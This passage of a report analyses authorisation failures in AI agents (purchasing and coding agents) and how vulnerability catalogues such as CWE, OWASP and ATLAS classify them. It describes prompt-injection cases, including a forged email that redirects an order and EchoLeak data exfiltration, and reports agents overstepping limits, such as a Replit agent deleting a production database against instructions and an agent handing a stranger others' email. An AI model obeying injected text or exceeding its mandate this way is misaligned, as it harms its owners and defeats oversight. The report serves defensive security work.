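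An agent and its helpers can also end up with different permissions. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 products. They classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. The software around the model contributed to the failure in 218 reports, the model in 168 and the user's review of requests in 105, and many reports involved more than one of these. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the whole set and then reviewed its work. People post about agents mainly when something goes wrong, so the counts show what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

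In one of these reports, background sub-agents in Claude Code silently refused themselves tools instead of asking the user for permission before they started, and permissions carried over inconsistently between sessions. The security company PromptArmor found the opposite fault in a Claude Code feature that starts sub-agents as part of a workflow. According to the documentation, these sub-agents would always run in a restricted mode that allowed only limited file editing without approval. PromptArmor's *claude dynamic workflows use incorrect permissions* reports that they instead inherited the mode of the user's session, even if that mode skipped approval altogether.

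The first fault blocks legitimate work and the second permits too much, but in both cases the user cannot tell from the main session what a child agent may do. One workaround is to set all permissions beforehand. cc-safe-setup, a configuration tool for Claude Code, advises users to put them in the settings file, which parent and child agents both read when a session starts, and to avoid granting any during the session. All agents then start with the same rules, but users must decide on every permission before they have seen what the work requires.

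### Asking a person who is somewhere else

An agent may need a permission that a person has not yet granted, and that person may be in a meeting when the agent asks. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard for reaching a user through a separate device. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) was written with bank counters and call centres in mind, but the procedure also suits the purchasing agent.

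1. The agent framework sends a request to the company's login server. It names the employee and the scope that the agent wants.
2. The server immediately returns an identifier for the request and contacts the employee's phone.
3. The employee logs in on the phone and approves or refuses.
4. The framework obtains an access token. It can ask the server repeatedly whether the answer has arrived (poll), wait for a notice and then collect the token (ping), or have the server deliver the token directly (push).

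South recommends CIBA for agents that need approval hours or days after the original instruction, because they can continue with other work while they wait. The approval request would have to stay valid long enough for the person to respond. In a sample reply published by Ping Identity, the request expires after 120 seconds, so an employee in a two-hour meeting would miss it. The client can ask for a longer period, but the server does not have to grant it.

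The standard also has an optional "binding message", a text that appears on both devices. South expects it to give users rich context about what the agent is trying to do, but Fernandez and colleagues designed it only as a short text that lets the user see that the request on the phone belongs to the transaction on the other device, for example by showing the same random code. A February 2026 profile by ConnectID (2026) makes the message mandatory when people share identity details and requires it to state the purpose, but it is still a text for a person to read.

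### Approving one exact order

Suppose the phone shows "Label printer, 430 dollars" and the employee approves. The agent receives a token with the scope `orders:pay`. If it then orders a printer for 480 dollars and sends it to Harbour Road, the supplier accepts the order because the token is valid and its scope is sufficient. Zhou and Zhang give a similar example, in which a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail server checks the credential correctly but cannot recover the limits the user set.

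To prevent this, the system must bind the approval to the exact arguments of the call. A trusted component writes out the shop, item, amount and address in a fixed format and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any of these details changes. It stores the digest with the approval. Before the order takes effect, the payment tool recomputes the digest and refuses the order if the two differ. The text on the phone must come from the same details, because if the model wrote its own summary, the employee could approve one order while the digest recorded another. CIBA's core standard has no field for such a digest, although it allows others to add one.

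Binding matters even more when several requests are open at once. Until version 2026.7.1, OpenClaw could mishandle approvals that its owner gave through the chat service Signal. Owners approved an action by reacting to the message that asked for it, but if the agent had sent other messages in the same conversation, a reaction to one of those could count as approval of the pending action, according to CVE-2026-100598, also reproduced by stack.watch. OpenClaw correctly identified the approver, who had the right to approve the action but was reacting to a different message.

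A digest of a command's arguments is of limited use when the arguments don't show what the command will do. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which the user could not judge from the approval request what would happen. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command does whatever the script contains, so the digest would have to cover the script as well. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, the user had let the agent act without asking.

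Their own system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes to files until the user has reviewed them and accepts or discards them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the changes in the other 3 were still waiting for the user's review. The method works because a computer can store changes to a file without making them final. It cannot reverse a payment or the exposure of a password that the agent has already read.

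### Checking against the current version

An approval for exact arguments can still be out of date if another agent has changed the thing it concerns. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* that when a component relies on a permission or a piece of stored data, it must establish that the permission or data is still valid at that moment, even if another component recorded it correctly earlier.

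In a demonstration on DSH, a research prototype that queues agents' actions for approval, one session read a file and asked to overwrite it. While that request was waiting, a second session obtained approval for its own change and saved a newer version. DSH then released the first session's approval, which nobody had withdrawn. It checked who was acting, on which file, with what operation and under which version of the permissions, but not whether the file had changed, so the older edit replaced the newer one.

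The repaired design uses the same approvals, which record a digest of the arguments and the file's revision number at the time of the request. Before the action runs, the system also compares that number with the file's current revision. If they differ, it refuses the action and the agent has to ask again. Zhang and colleagues compared the two designs in 300 prepared cases.

| State of the file | Cases | Without the revision check | With the revision check |
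|---|---|---|---|
| Another session had changed it | 160 | overwrote all 160 | refused all 160 |
| Nobody had changed it | 40 | applied all 40 | applied all 40 |
| Changed, then approved again | 100 | applied all 100 | applied all 100 |

In a simulation of 4,000 further episodes with varying delays, the design without the check undid newer work 1,502 times, while the design with the check never did and refused no valid requests. There is much less evidence from real models. Only one of eight live runs released an approval after the file had changed, and that run overwrote the newer version. The tests show that the fault exists and that the repair works as designed, but they do not measure how often people lose work this way.

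The comparison of revision numbers has to be part of the write itself, like the final check that Santos-Grueiro proposes for payments. Programs that edit permission lists in Google's Zanzibar use the same technique. The write succeeds only if the list has not changed since the program read it, and otherwise the program starts again.

Zhang and colleagues also found a case in which the outdated item was data. Servers that run language models often store the computation for text that many prompts share, to avoid repeating it. The researchers interrupted the loading of one such stored computation for a customer, Alpha. The server's index still listed all 256 tokens (units of text) as ready, although only 128 had loaded. When a second customer, Beta, used the same text, the model produced a well-formed tool call that named Alpha in all 10 runs. After a repair, all 10 calls named Beta.

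No system carried out these calls, and they contained none of Alpha's private data. They would have done harm only if a tool had taken the customer's name from the model's output instead of from Beta's login. Authentication had worked throughout, which is another reason not to let a model supply the identity that a permission depends on.

### What agreement costs

Components that must agree have to wait for one another. Pang and colleagues report that Zanzibar answers 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds and was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years, which means at most about five minutes of downtime a year. It can do this because most checks read a nearby copy of the permission data. Always reading the latest data would require messages between distant data centres, which take longer and fail when a connection fails.

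A shared budget has no such shortcut, because every reservation changes the balance that the next one depends on. If the ledger handles one reservation at a time, the delay is negligible for two buying agents, but a large number making requests at once would have to queue. Each additional service that must respond also makes a purchase less reliable. If the ledger, the approval server and the shop are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three are available about 99.7% of the time (0.999³). The agent would then be unable to buy anything for about 26 hours a year, compared with about 9 if it depended on only one service.

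The company can avoid the ledger by dividing the money in advance. If each agent gets 250 dollars, the two can work without contact and cannot overspend, but neither can buy its 400-dollar item, even though the full budget would cover one of the items.

Waiting for human approval causes the longest delays. If the ledger reserves 430 dollars while the employee considers the printer, the scanner agent has only 70 dollars available until the employee answers. Checking the balance after approval instead would leave the money free, but the employee might then approve an order that the budget no longer covers. Users can also fail to notice that an agent is waiting. A user of the coding agent Cursor found that a background sub-agent had stopped without any sign because it needed approval for a command. Since version 3.17, Cursor's list of agents shows which ones are waiting for an answer.

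## Can the standard catalogues of software flaws describe these failures?

A company that finds a fault in its purchasing agent will want to know whether others have had it, how serious it is and how to fix it. Security teams usually look first in two public catalogues run by MITRE, an American non-profit. CVE lists individual flaws in products, and CWE lists the types of weakness behind them. Both are much older than AI agents, and researchers who count agent failures usually count entries in these catalogues.

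### What an entry contains

CVE-2025-54583 is a typical CVE record. It describes a flaw in GitProxy, a program that sits between developers and their code server and can require approval before they upload changes. In versions up to 1.19.1, a user could bypass the approvals by uploading several branches (parallel versions of the code) at once. The record, as reproduced by the public vulnerability database GCVE, also gives the repaired version (1.19.2), the organisation that assigned the identifier (GitHub) and a CWE type (CWE-863, incorrect authorisation). A security team can compare the version numbers with its own installation to see whether it has to act.

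A CWE entry describes a type of mistake that could occur in many products. MITRE's *CWE-862*, on missing authorisation, covers any product that does not check authorisation when somebody tries to use a resource or perform an action. The entry also lists consequences, remedies, detection methods, related entries and examples. In one example, a bulletin board requires users to log in but then lets them read any private message by entering its number. MITRE says such weaknesses may arise when developers move a single-user application to a multi-user environment. OpenClaw has the same problem when an owner connects an agent designed for one trusted operator to a shared Discord server.

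### From pillars to variants

CWE arranges its weaknesses in a hierarchy, from the most abstract to the most specific.

| Level | How specific it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A theme that many weaknesses share | CWE-284, improper access control |
| Class | Usually independent of any language or technology | CWE-285, improper authorisation, and below it CWE-862 (missing) and CWE-863 (incorrect) |
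| Base | Detailed enough to suggest particular ways to detect and prevent it | CWE-425, direct request, where a user reaches a restricted web page by entering its address |
| Variant | Tied to a certain type of product, language or technology | CWE-926, improper export of Android application components |

Version 5.0 of the catalogue, announced in MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) on 28 October, contains 956 weaknesses. It introduces a field called "dimensions" for the aspects that define a weakness, such as the behaviour involved or the resource affected. The dimensions of CWE-285 are "improper" and "authorization", and those of CWE-862 are "missing" and "authorization". A developer who reads "missing" knows to write a check, while "improper" could also mean that an existing check needs repair.

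### Why MITRE discourages broad labels

Assigning a CWE type to a real vulnerability is called mapping. MITRE's *CWE-285* discourages mapping to that entry because a more specific one will often fit. It suggests CWE-862, CWE-863 or CWE-732, which covers incorrect permissions on a critical resource. MITRE also discourages mapping to CWE-284, the top-level entry above it. CVE Find's *CWE-284 Detail* reproduces MITRE's explanation that people often misuse the name "improper access control" in reports that contain little information, and that the entry is not useful for studying trends. A rise in the number of flaws with this label would not show whether developers were omitting more checks, writing more faulty ones or reporting flaws in less detail.

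People still use the broad labels, even when an entry is marked as discouraged. In July 2026, GCVE's *CWE-285 Improper Authorization* listed 2,831 vulnerabilities under one such entry. They include the sender-list flaw in OpenClaw's Twitch plugin, for which CWE-863 would have been more exact because the plugin had a check that returned the wrong result.

Narrower labels can be ambiguous too. According to its CVE summary, GitProxy skipped its checks, which sounds like missing authorisation, but the record classifies the flaw as incorrect authorisation. Both labels are defensible because GitProxy had a check but did not apply it on the route that bypassed approval. Agent software often has this kind of gap, as with IronClaw's unrestricted route through MCP servers. CWE-638, "Not Using Complete Mediation", fits these cases, and MITRE places it under missing authorisation.

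### Entries for generative AI

A working group with members from industry and government reviews proposals for AI-related entries, according to Cisco. In April 2026, MITRE's *CWE VIEW* brought together 17 weaknesses that are unique to AI products or common in them. Thirteen are general software weaknesses, including missing authorisation and command injection. The other four are specific to AI:

- CWE-1039: a recognition system does not detect or handle inputs that somebody has altered to mislead it.
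- CWE-1426: a product does not adequately validate the output of a generative model.
- CWE-1427: a product builds prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' input from developers' instructions, which allows prompt injection.
- CWE-1434: a product's settings cause a generative model to produce too many errors.

None of the four directly concerns permissions. CWE-1426 comes closest, because a tool call is model output and Mellafe Zuvic found that agent frameworks run such calls without checking whether the argument values are authorised. However, the entry assumes an intended policy that the output should follow. Validation cannot reject Harbour Road if the company has never decided where its orders may go.

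CWE-1427 also affects the statistics because it is a child of command injection, as GCVE's *CWE 1427* shows. If an email leads an agent to misuse its access and a security team maps the flaw to CWE-1427, the case counts as an injection, even if narrower permissions would have prevented the harm. MITRE acknowledges in its notes on the AI view that attacks on AI systems are still difficult to separate from the weaknesses that make them possible.

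The most relevant change for excess authority is in an older entry, MITRE's *CWE-250*, which covers execution with unnecessary privileges. It now lists "Excessive Agency" as an alternative term and includes a warning that designers of AI agents may use components with more privileges than the user intends. CWE-250 is a base-level entry, the level MITRE prefers for mapping vulnerabilities.

### Five failures and their nearest labels

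The table applies the catalogue to five failures from the purchasing case.

| Failure | Nearest type | What the label captures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts orders from anyone in a chat | CWE-862, missing authorisation | A check is absent where one belongs | What a stranger can do through this particular agent |
| A forged email changes the delivery address | CWE-441, confused deputy | An outsider benefits from access they lack | The outsider supplied only one argument of a genuine order |
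| The agent pays on Monday's approval after the employee's limit falls on Wednesday | CWE-367, time-of-check to time-of-use; partly CWE-613, insufficient session expiration | A condition changed between the check and the payment | Which system should have noticed the change |
| Two agents spend 800 dollars of a shared 500 | CWE-362, race condition | Both agents used the balance at the same time | Overspending that does not depend on timing |
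| The agent can charge 5,000 dollars for a 500-dollar task | CWE-250, unnecessary privileges; partly CWE-1220, insufficient granularity of access control | The agent has more privilege than it needs | The task, which determines how much it needs |

The missing sender check fits its label best. A developer can add the check, and MITRE's advice to deny access by default applies to agents unchanged. But the consequences of leaving it out depend on the installation, since it might expose a calendar at one company and a payment card at another.

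The forged email meets all three conditions that MITRE's *CWE-441* sets for a confused deputy. The agent has access that the fraudster lacks, the fraudster cannot place the order directly, and the agent was not meant to forward requests on the fraudster's behalf. The recommended remedy works less well. In MITRE's hardware example, a program that may not read protected memory gets another component to copy the data for it. That component should pass on the identity of the program that started the request, so that the memory's access control can refuse the request. The printer order can already carry the employee's identity, and the employee did start the purchase, so checking identity would not catch the fraud. The system would also have to record where the address came from, which the entry's definition and remedy do not cover.

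The confused deputy label is also rarely used. In June 2026, CVELogic's *CWE-441* counted 89 CVE records with it, while CVELogic's *CWE-862* counted 8,145 for missing authorisation. These counts don't show that confused deputies themselves are rare. MITRE notes that the idea could apply to most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker. In a database injection, for instance, the attacker gets a program to misuse its access to the database, but the flaw will normally get the more specific injection label.

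The label for the stale approval depends on what counts as the thing that changed. CWE-367 fits if the employee's limit counts as the resource the agent checked. CWE-613 may not fit, because it concerns old session credentials that still work, and the employee's login could have been valid all week. If the agent framework was supposed to recheck the limit and didn't, it has a defect that a CVE record can describe. Five of the 17 repaired flaws that Santos-Grueiro collected were of this kind. If the limit is in the finance department's software and the order is in the supplier's queue, each product may have worked as documented, and no product has a version to repair.

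CWE-362, the entry for race conditions, describes a ledger that lets two agents read the same balance before either has paid. Reserving the money in one atomic step would fix that. But if each agent has its own token for up to 500 dollars, the two can spend 1,000 dollars between them even if one starts after the other has finished. This is not a race condition, because there is no shared balance.

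CWE-250, the label for excess authority, has a different problem. It compares a program's privileges with the minimum it requires, and an agent's minimum can change with every instruction, while a mail server's hardly changes from day to day. A 5,000-dollar limit is excessive for buying a label printer but may be necessary for buying four laptops. CWE-1220, as reproduced by cve.yack.one, covers access controls that are too coarse to keep out unauthorised parties, but the purchasing agent is authorised to use the card. CWE has a name for this type of failure, but the CVE list has no place for the individual case, because the card, the framework and the shop all work as documented.

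### What 295 advisories recorded

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examines how well such labels describe reported flaws. The researchers searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms related to language models and found 295 advisories with 99 different CWE types. The most frequent were code injection (24), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialisation (22), in which a program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker may have altered. None of the ten most frequent types was specifically about authorisation. The researchers conclude that software built on language models has inherited familiar weaknesses and shows no new type at the level of code.

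That conclusion follows partly from the method. The CWE counts use labels that the advisories already had, so a weakness that CWE has no type for could not appear as a new type. Each advisory describes a flaw in a software package, so the source also excludes excess authority that arises from the way an owner combines sound products. The overall counts include 35 advisories, out of 295, for packages whose main function had nothing to do with language models.

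Authorisation flaws may also be harder to find. MITRE rates automated source code analysis as having limited effectiveness in detecting missing authorisation, because a tool may not be able to tell whether a function lacks a check by mistake or because anyone is meant to use it. The study does show that many of the defects people report in this software are ordinary ones, which developers already know how to repair.

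The researchers then looked for risks that the labels did not capture. They drew a random sample of 100 from the 260 advisories on packages that implement language-model functions or often support them. Two of the researchers read each advisory and assigned it one or more of the ten risks in OWASP's list for language-model applications. Their agreement before discussion was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76.

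| Risk | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption of resources | 17 |
| Improper handling of model output | 12 |
| Poisoned data or models | 7 |
| Weaknesses in stored text representations | 1 |

The total exceeds 100 because 37 advisories had more than one label. Excessive agency, where a model has too much freedom or too many permissions, is the label most relevant to authorisation. Given the sample size, its share of all 260 advisories is plausibly between about 14% and 26%. The two CWE types for command injection accompanied it most often, with 8 and 5 cases. From those two CWE types alone, a reader would learn that a program passed unsafe text to a command interpreter, but not that a model could choose the text and had the authority to run it.

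Shifat and colleagues describe one advisory in which an attacker's prompt influenced the arguments of a tool call. The software passed those arguments, without restricting them, to a component that runs commands. The label "command injection" describes only the last step. Seven advisories in the sample combined prompt injection, improper handling of output and excessive agency.

The supply chain figure is less informative because that risk can fit a flaw in almost any third-party package. It covers compromised models, data, tools and dependencies, and in the sample it occurred with 37 different CWE types.

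The missing information matters more for deciding which flaws are urgent than for repairing them. A developer fixes a command injection in much the same way whether a person or a model wrote the text. But a company with 50 unrepaired flaws would want to start with those that a stranger's email could reach through an agent. GitHub's advisories have no field to record whether a language model is involved, so the researchers had to examine all 133 affected packages by hand. Adding such a field would be a modest change, though it would help only with flaws that have an advisory.

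### An exposure with no product to patch

*The Vulnerability With No CVE*, a position paper from August 2026, proposes a record for exposures that have no advisory because no product is defective. It calls such an exposure an "agentic posture vulnerability", where "posture" means the lasting arrangement of an agent's tools, credentials, approval settings, network access and monitoring. All three authors work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents, so they have a commercial interest in persuading companies to track these exposures. The paper does not evaluate any product, however.

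In its main example, three developers on a team had turned off the approval of individual commands because the confirmations interrupted their work. Their computers also held credentials that could reach production databases, which a business uses for its live services. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a database table, on production systems. Both were temporary tables that the developers had recently created and intended to rebuild. No production data was lost, and a review found that both deletions were authorised.

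The company had no incident to report and no defective product to patch, but nothing in the system would have distinguished a temporary table from a customer table before the deletion. The accompanying table shows how the paper's four conditions apply to this case and to the purchasing agent.

| Condition | Database case | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| The arrangement lasts beyond a single event | Approvals stay off and the credentials stay in place | The card remains available between orders |
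| It applies to a type of task that people approve or expect | Debugging | Buying office equipment |
| The agent can cause an effect with serious consequences | Deleting production tables | Charging up to 5,000 dollars |
| The effect exceeds the mandate, lacks a required check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence to govern it | No independent check precedes a deletion | A charge above 500 dollars exceeds the instruction |

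The record would name an owner and stay open until somebody narrows the agent's authority, adds the missing check or accepts the risk for a fixed period. For the database case, the paper suggests read-only access by default, temporary permission to make changes and separate approval for deletions. The team would then have to retest every affected configuration before closing the record. An alert for `DROP TABLE` would not be enough, because an agent given another task could do damage with a different command.

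The paper leaves true product defects to CVE. For example, Claude Code had a default allowlist that let an attacker read files and send their contents over the network. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.4, and the flaw is listed as CVE-2025-55284. But according to the paper, no single version update can fix the problem of giving an agent too much freedom.

The evidence for the proposal is thin. The database case is anonymised and its records are confidential, so outsiders can't check it, and one team's case can't show how common such exposures are. The fourth condition also requires judgement. If the company had never required a check before deletions, an auditor could dispute whether one was missing. The definition might also cover too much, because almost any agent with access to a command line can delete something important outside its usual tasks. Unless a company is strict about which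 consequences count as serious, it could end up with an open record for every agent it runs.

### Would configuration management have caught it?

Administrators have long handled risky settings through configuration management, keeping a list of approved settings and correcting any departures from it. They could reasonably ask why agents need a new category of vulnerability. The paper cites a 2011 guide to configuration management from NIST, the US standards institute, and accepts that excessive privileges and unsafe defaults can cause exposure even when no software is broken. It claims only to offer a better way to record and manage existing root causes of risk, not to have found a new one.

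The objection is convincing in the database case. The deletions were possible because approvals were off and the agents could access production credentials. A rule against having both at once would have flagged all three developers before any agent ran a command, without anyone needing to know what the agents were working on. The paper objects that a finding of "approvals disabled" omits the access to production, which determines whether the setting matters. That is a fair criticism of rules that check one setting at a time, but a company can also write rules about combinations. The paper itself cites 2002 research on attack graphs, which show how separate conditions can combine to make a harmful outcome possible.

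Configuration management has more difficulty when the same settings suit one task but not another. Suppose the purchasing agent has a card limit of 5,000 dollars all day, and buys laptops in the morning and a label printer in the afternoon. The limit is higher than the printer requires, but checking it against the list of approved settings finds nothing wrong. To detect the excess, somebody has to record what each type of task requires.

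The proposed record has a "mandate basis" field for this, which draws on instructions, work tickets and company policy. This evidence may support an effect, contradict it or leave its status unknown. Somebody still has to collect and interpret it, and tests by Yan and colleagues showed that models are not yet a reliable substitute. If tasks change every hour, it may be simpler to give the agent a temporary credential for each purchase than to maintain a record of its excess authority.

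The paper lists four hypotheses for testing its approach. One is that teams using the new record will assign more exposures to an owner and confirm more repairs than teams that respond only to alerts. None of the four compares the record with configuration management that includes rules about combinations, so even favourable results would not answer the administrators' objection. In the meantime, a company could add two fields to its existing inventory of settings, one for the tasks it expects each agent to do and one for the most serious effect the agent can cause.

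## What do catalogues written for AI systems add?

CWE lists mistakes in software, so it helps little when every part of an agent works as documented. Of three newer catalogues, OWASP's lists risks, MITRE's ATLAS lists attackers' techniques, and AVID collects evidence that AI systems have failed.

### Risks, techniques and evidence

OWASP (2025) published the current OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, the 2026 edition, on 9 December 2025 with the help of more than 100 specialists. Its ten entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, are broad risks that teams should consider when designing or defending an agent. The entry on permissions is ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse. In its launch announcement, OWASP describes the incidents behind this entry as cases where leaked credentials let agents "operate far beyond their intended scope".

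The entry covers more than leaks. The security training site Snyk paraphrases it as the abuse of delegation, inherited roles and cached credentials to gain access. Snyk adds that least privilege is hard to enforce on an agent without its own identity.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2026), now at version 2026.07, groups attackers' techniques under 16 tactics, or aims, such as getting into a system or gaining higher permissions. It rates each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realised. In February, MITRE (2026) used the catalogue to map attacks on OpenClaw and identify chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depend on and that a defender would want to block first.

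AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, holds records about particular models, datasets and systems. It sorts failures by whether they concern security, ethics or performance, and by the stage of development at which they arise. A record must include evidence of a failure but need not identify a faulty line of code.

### The forged email and the stale approval

Two of the purchasing agent's failures show how differently these catalogues work. In the first, a forged email sends Sam's printer to Harbour Road. In the second, an order is paid on Monday's approval after the employee's limit has fallen.

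| Catalogue | Forged email | Stale approval |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | ASI01 (goal hijack), ASI02 (tool misuse) and arguably ASI03 | ASI03 |
| ATLAS | Impersonation, planting a prompt through email, and AI Agent Tool Invocation | Outside its subject, because nobody attacked |
| AVID | A security failure, with logs or a reproduction as evidence | A failure of the whole system, since the model did what it was told |

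ATLAS adds most to the analysis of the forged email, because it breaks the attack into steps. The fraudster impersonates a supplier, plants text where an agent will read it, and so gets the agent to use its ordering tool. In its description of tool invocation, MITRE notes that an agent may have tools its users can't reach directly, and that attackers can abuse this. This is the problem Hardy called the confused deputy, though the description doesn't use that term. A defender can look for a control at each step, whereas the CWE entry for confused deputies describes only the relationship between the parties.

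The catalogue can also expose a weakness in a proposed control. David C passed on a suggestion to lower an agent's privileges while it handles a stranger's text. ATLAS lists a technique, Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, that could get around this. The email could ask the agent to use the new address the next time the employee orders something, when the agent would be handling the employee's request with full privileges. The company would have to keep track of where the address came from for as long as the agent remembered it.

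ATLAS covers the stale approval only if somebody exploits the delay on purpose. OWASP covers it as Workflow Authorization Drift. AVID could hold a record of it, but would group it with the forged email under the broad heading of security. The two failures need different fixes, since rechecking the employee's limit would do nothing about a false address.

### One code, several repairs

ASI03 has the same difficulty. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's guide to the entry, lists its common patterns. Four of them would have different CWE types and need different repairs.

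| Pattern under ASI03 | Nearest CWE type | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A manager agent gives a helper all of its access | CWE-250, unnecessary privileges | Pass on only the rights that the task needs |
| An agent keeps credentials that a later session misuses | CWE-613, insufficient session expiration | Delete or expire them when the session ends |
| A weak agent gets a more powerful one to act for it | CWE-441, confused deputy | Check the rights of whoever started the request |
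| A permission changes between the check and the action | CWE-367, time-of-check to time-of-use | Check again as part of the action |

If a team knows only that an incident was classified as "ASI03", it can tell which specialists to call but not what to change. The same is true of CWE-284, improper access control.

Some of the other entries name an outcome. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions not to make changes. OWASP gives this event as an example of ASI10, Rogue Agents. The label fairly describes what the agent did but does not identify which control to add, such as read-only credentials, required approval for deletions or a freeze enforced in the database itself. ASI08, Cascading Failures, similarly describes how far a fault spread but not where it began.

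Labels can also lead developers to the wrong repair. Kodathala mapped eight types of attack from *Agents of Chaos* to OWASP's older list for language-model applications, to ATLAS and to a taxonomy from Cisco. Kodathala gave three labels to obeying an instruction from someone other than the owner: unauthorised use, prompt injection and excessive agency. In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash gave a researcher other people's email because the researcher asked for it. A developer who reads "prompt injection" may start building a filter for suspicious text, when a check on the requester's rights would have stopped the disclosure. In Kodathala's mapping, none of the three taxonomies covers tampering with records of what an agent did, although an investigator would need those records to choose among the labels.

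### What the Agent Incident Registry counted

The largest attempt to apply OWASP's codes to actual events is a registry hosted by the security company Enkrypt AI. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes its contents as of 5 September 2026. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each record needed a supporting quotation from a source the team had retrieved. The statistics exclude another 52 leads that lacked such support.

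Each record covers one event, campaign or vulnerability, however many people it affected. The registry also separates realised harm, where a real party suffered consequences, from a demonstration that harm was possible.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse observed in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
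| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Without this separation, a list of examples can make a possible loss look like an actual one. OWASP's launch announcement describes its examples as "not theoretical risks" and illustrates goal hijack with EchoLeak, a flaw through which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data. The flaw was real, but the registry records it as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer. This keeps it separate from actual losses such as the deleted database.

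The registry assigns OWASP codes by written rules, which use a record's structured fields where possible and its title or notes otherwise. ASI01 requires that an attacker's content redirected the agent. ASI02 requires that the agent used a legitimate tool unsafely but within its privileges. ASI03 applies if someone abused delegation, credentials, authorisation, identity or inherited privileges.

The forged email meets the conditions for ASI01 and ASI02, and it also meets those for ASI03 if using the employee's authority for a fraudster counts as abuse. The stale approval is harder to code because the agent used lapsed authority but nobody set out to abuse it. One coder could reasonably assign ASI03 and another reject it.

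Of the 487 records, 36 fell outside the scope of OWASP's list, mostly because they involved physical systems without generative AI, such as vehicles. Each of the other 451 received at least one code, and 350 of them (78%) received more than one. The 451 records received 964 codes in total, an average of 2.14 each.

Because the rules were meant to give each record within scope a code, full coverage shows that the categories are wide enough, but not that they separate failures that differ. A catalogue with a single category for every failure would also cover all 451 records. Testing whether the categories separate different failures would require two people to code the same records without seeing each other's answers. It would also help to know whether records with the same code needed similar repairs.

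Kumar and colleagues report no agreement statistic of the kind that Akhond and colleagues gave for the OpenClaw reports, because one curator assigned or settled the original labels and a second person reviewed all 487 records with those labels in view. For 175 of the 451 records within scope (39%), the OWASP codes come from the rules alone. The team doesn't present codes that the rules added as independent human judgements.

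The number of records under ASI03 is a poor measure of how often agents misuse authority, because it depends on a broad rule, labels of unknown reliability and who publishes. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, and none of those 75 involved realised harm.

Kumar and colleagues say that their counts cannot be used to estimate how common any type of failure is. However, the registry's public page, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), suggests that researchers could use the registry to settle whether goal hijack accounts for most real-world agent incidents. At best, a query would show whether goal hijack accounts for most incidents in the registry. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives the company an interest in what the registry includes and how it labels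 events.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests, because that requires only examples of what has happened, not reliable rates. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker places instructions in a tool's reply. Every case needs an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database unprompted, as in some of the registry's 92 safety failures.

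### Separate catalogues or an added layer

Those 92 records are also the best argument for cataloguing agent failures separately, because some of these events involved neither a defective product, which a CVE entry requires, nor an attacker, which ATLAS requires. OWASP's list is easier to use for planning than CWE. A team about to give an agent a company card can discuss OWASP's ten risks in an afternoon, but not CWE's hundreds of weaknesses.

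The alternative is to keep CWE and add a layer that records how the model was involved. Akhond and colleagues did this with the OpenClaw reports, partly because CWE did not cleanly capture problems such as memory poisoning. One of their Reddit reports maps to five CWE types, including CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information. In their reconstruction of how such an exposure could happen, a user asks the agent to debug a project, the agent opens a configuration file that contains passwords, and the passwords end up in its reply. CWE-200 identifies the exposure, and the added layer can record that the passwords passed through the text the model was reading. That suggests keeping secrets out of files the agent is likely to open.

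Layering has practical advantages too. Security tools and CVE records already use CWE types, so a company can compare its agent software with its other software. One record can describe both the weakness and the route to it, so nobody has to choose between classifying the forged email as an injection and as an access failure. The added layer would also record whether a model could trigger the flaw, which the CWE labels on the 295 GitHub advisories left out.

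MITRE already does something similar with attack techniques, using an older entry where one fits and writing a new one where none does. Several ATLAS entries, such as Impersonation, refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The entry for AI Agent Tool Invocation has no such reference.

The layered approach would fail if every record had to have a CWE type, because people would force a label onto cases where no product was defective, such as the database team that had turned approvals off. If a record may state that no product was at fault, layering is the better choice for recording incidents and flaws, and OWASP's list can still serve well as a planning checklist. This judgement rests on how the catalogues are built. A direct test would give the same incidents to two groups of engineers, one using OWASP codes and the other using CWE types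 with the added layer, and compare how often each group chose a repair that worked.

### What a useful record would contain

A record should let a stranger work out what the agent was supposed to do, what it could do, and which change would have prevented the harm. For the two purchases it might look like this:

| Field | Forged email | Stale approval |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Buy Sam's printer for up to 500 dollars, for the office | Buy the printer within the employee's limit |
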